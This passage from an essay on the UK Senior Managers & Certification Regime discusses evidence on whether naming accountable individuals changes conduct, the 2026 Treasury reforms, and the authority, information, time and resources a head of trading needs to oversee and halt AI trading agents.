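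Many senior managers were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business. They were reluctant to describe good practice themselves and tended to want more guidance from the regulator. The FCA replied that it could not write an exhaustive list for every situation, and that one would not help. Seven years later, during the Mills Review, firms asked for much the same guidance about AI.

Some firms also described a culture of fear in the early days. It had largely gone by 2019, partly because firms had encouraged open challenge and partly because they found the regulators more collaborative than expected. This fits the argument about near misses, since people are more willing to report a problem when they don't expect it to be used against them.

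The regime was less well established below senior managers. Many firms could not explain what would count as a breach of the conduct rules in their business, and most could not show that their way of assessing certified staff worked. The portfolio manager and the trader who watches the agents are likely to be at this level. A firm might therefore have a head of trading who fully understands their duties and dealers who have had only general training.

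This is fairly weak evidence that naming people changes conduct. The interviewers did not check what they heard against documents, and people talking to their own regulator about its rules have a reason to be positive. Most firms also said they had begun changing their culture before the regime started, because of past misconduct, new rules on pay and the separation of retail from investment banking. The FCA now labels the review historical.

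The regime's gradual introduction offers a better test. For more than three years, it required banks, but not asset managers, to have named senior managers. A researcher could compare how often each group had serious trading errors before and during that period. If errors fell faster at banks, that would be some evidence that naming people reduces them. Other reforms affecting banks at the time would complicate the comparison, but it would measure what happened on dealing desks, not only what managers said about it.

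### The reforms of 2026

By 2026 the government had decided that much of the regime's paperwork did too little to justify the work it required. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) states that several of the legal requirements "don't deliver additional improvements in governance or conduct". The government and both regulators aim to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability.

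The Treasury plans these changes to the law:

- It will take the certification rules, including the yearly renewal of certificates, out of the statute. The regulators can then write lighter rules of their own.
- For some senior roles, firms will assess a candidate themselves and notify the regulator, without waiting for its approval. The people they appoint will have the same duties as other senior managers.
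- It will repeal the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities and leave the regulators to set new ones.
- Firms will no longer have a statutory duty to train staff in the conduct rules or to report breaches of them, though the regulators may require either.

These changes need an Act of Parliament, and the Treasury intends to introduce a bill as soon as parliamentary time allows. The regulators published a first set of changes to their own rules on 22 April and plan to consult on more once the bill is introduced.

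Respondents complained mostly about paperwork. Firms with many certified staff reported thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. The Treasury received only 58 responses, many from firms and trade associations that bear the cost of the rules, so they are a poor guide to how much the rules protect anyone else. They do suggest that an organisation can name many people without taking much notice of who they are. A firm that named a person for each of 500 agents could easily do the same.

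Respondents wanted to stop updating statements of responsibilities for minor changes, such as a temporary delegation or cover for someone who is away. The proposal would save work, but it matters particularly for dealing desks, because an agent can sell $10 million of shares on the one day the head of trading is on leave. Some respondents suggested keeping internal records of less significant changes. For trading agents, those records should identify who could stop the agents at any given hour. The new rules should still require an updated statement when a desk first lets agents send orders.

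Several firms also told the Treasury in the consultation that individual accountability puts off candidates from abroad, especially from the United States. The regime is working if those candidates would have run the agents badly. But it may equally put off careful people who read the terms closely, and leave the job to someone less careful about what they sign.

### What a named person needs

Whether naming a person is accountability or scapegoating depends largely on what the firm gave that person before the loss. Four things matter most, and a firm can check for all of them before an accident.

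| Condition | What the head of trading should have | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The power to stop any agent at once, without asking permission | Hold a drill, or find the last time they used it |
| Information | Reports of refused orders, corrected quantities, near misses and suppliers' updates | Ask them what the research agent got wrong last month |
| Time | Hours set aside each week for the agents, and delays long enough for a person to step in | Compare their diary with the number of agents they answer for |
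| Resources | Money for testing, enough reviewers, and someone on duty whenever the agents trade | Look at what happened to their last request for staff |

The Undark article argues that the owner of an agent must have an absolute right to pause or disable it, without having to bargain over the decision. That right can still be useless if the owner is punished for using it. Suppose the head of trading stops a sale because the quantity looks odd, but the quantity turns out to be right and the price falls while the agents are idle. If the firm takes the resulting $50,000 loss out of the head of trading's bonus, they will hesitate to stop a sale next time. The firm should judge the decision by what the head of trading could see when making it.

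The conditions also determine how much a person should answer for. A portfolio manager who had the information and time to decide on one order can fairly answer for that decision. The head of trading should answer for the queue, the screen and the staffing.

When a condition is missing, the firm should find out who withheld it. The supplier may have refused to give notice of updates, leaving the head of trading without some of the information they needed, or the board may have left them too little time by giving them 40 agents to oversee on top of a full-time job. If the head of trading asked for a second reviewer in March and the chief executive refused, the chief executive should have to explain April's misread order. The head of trading would still have to explain why they kept the agents running if they could have switched them off until a reviewer arrived.
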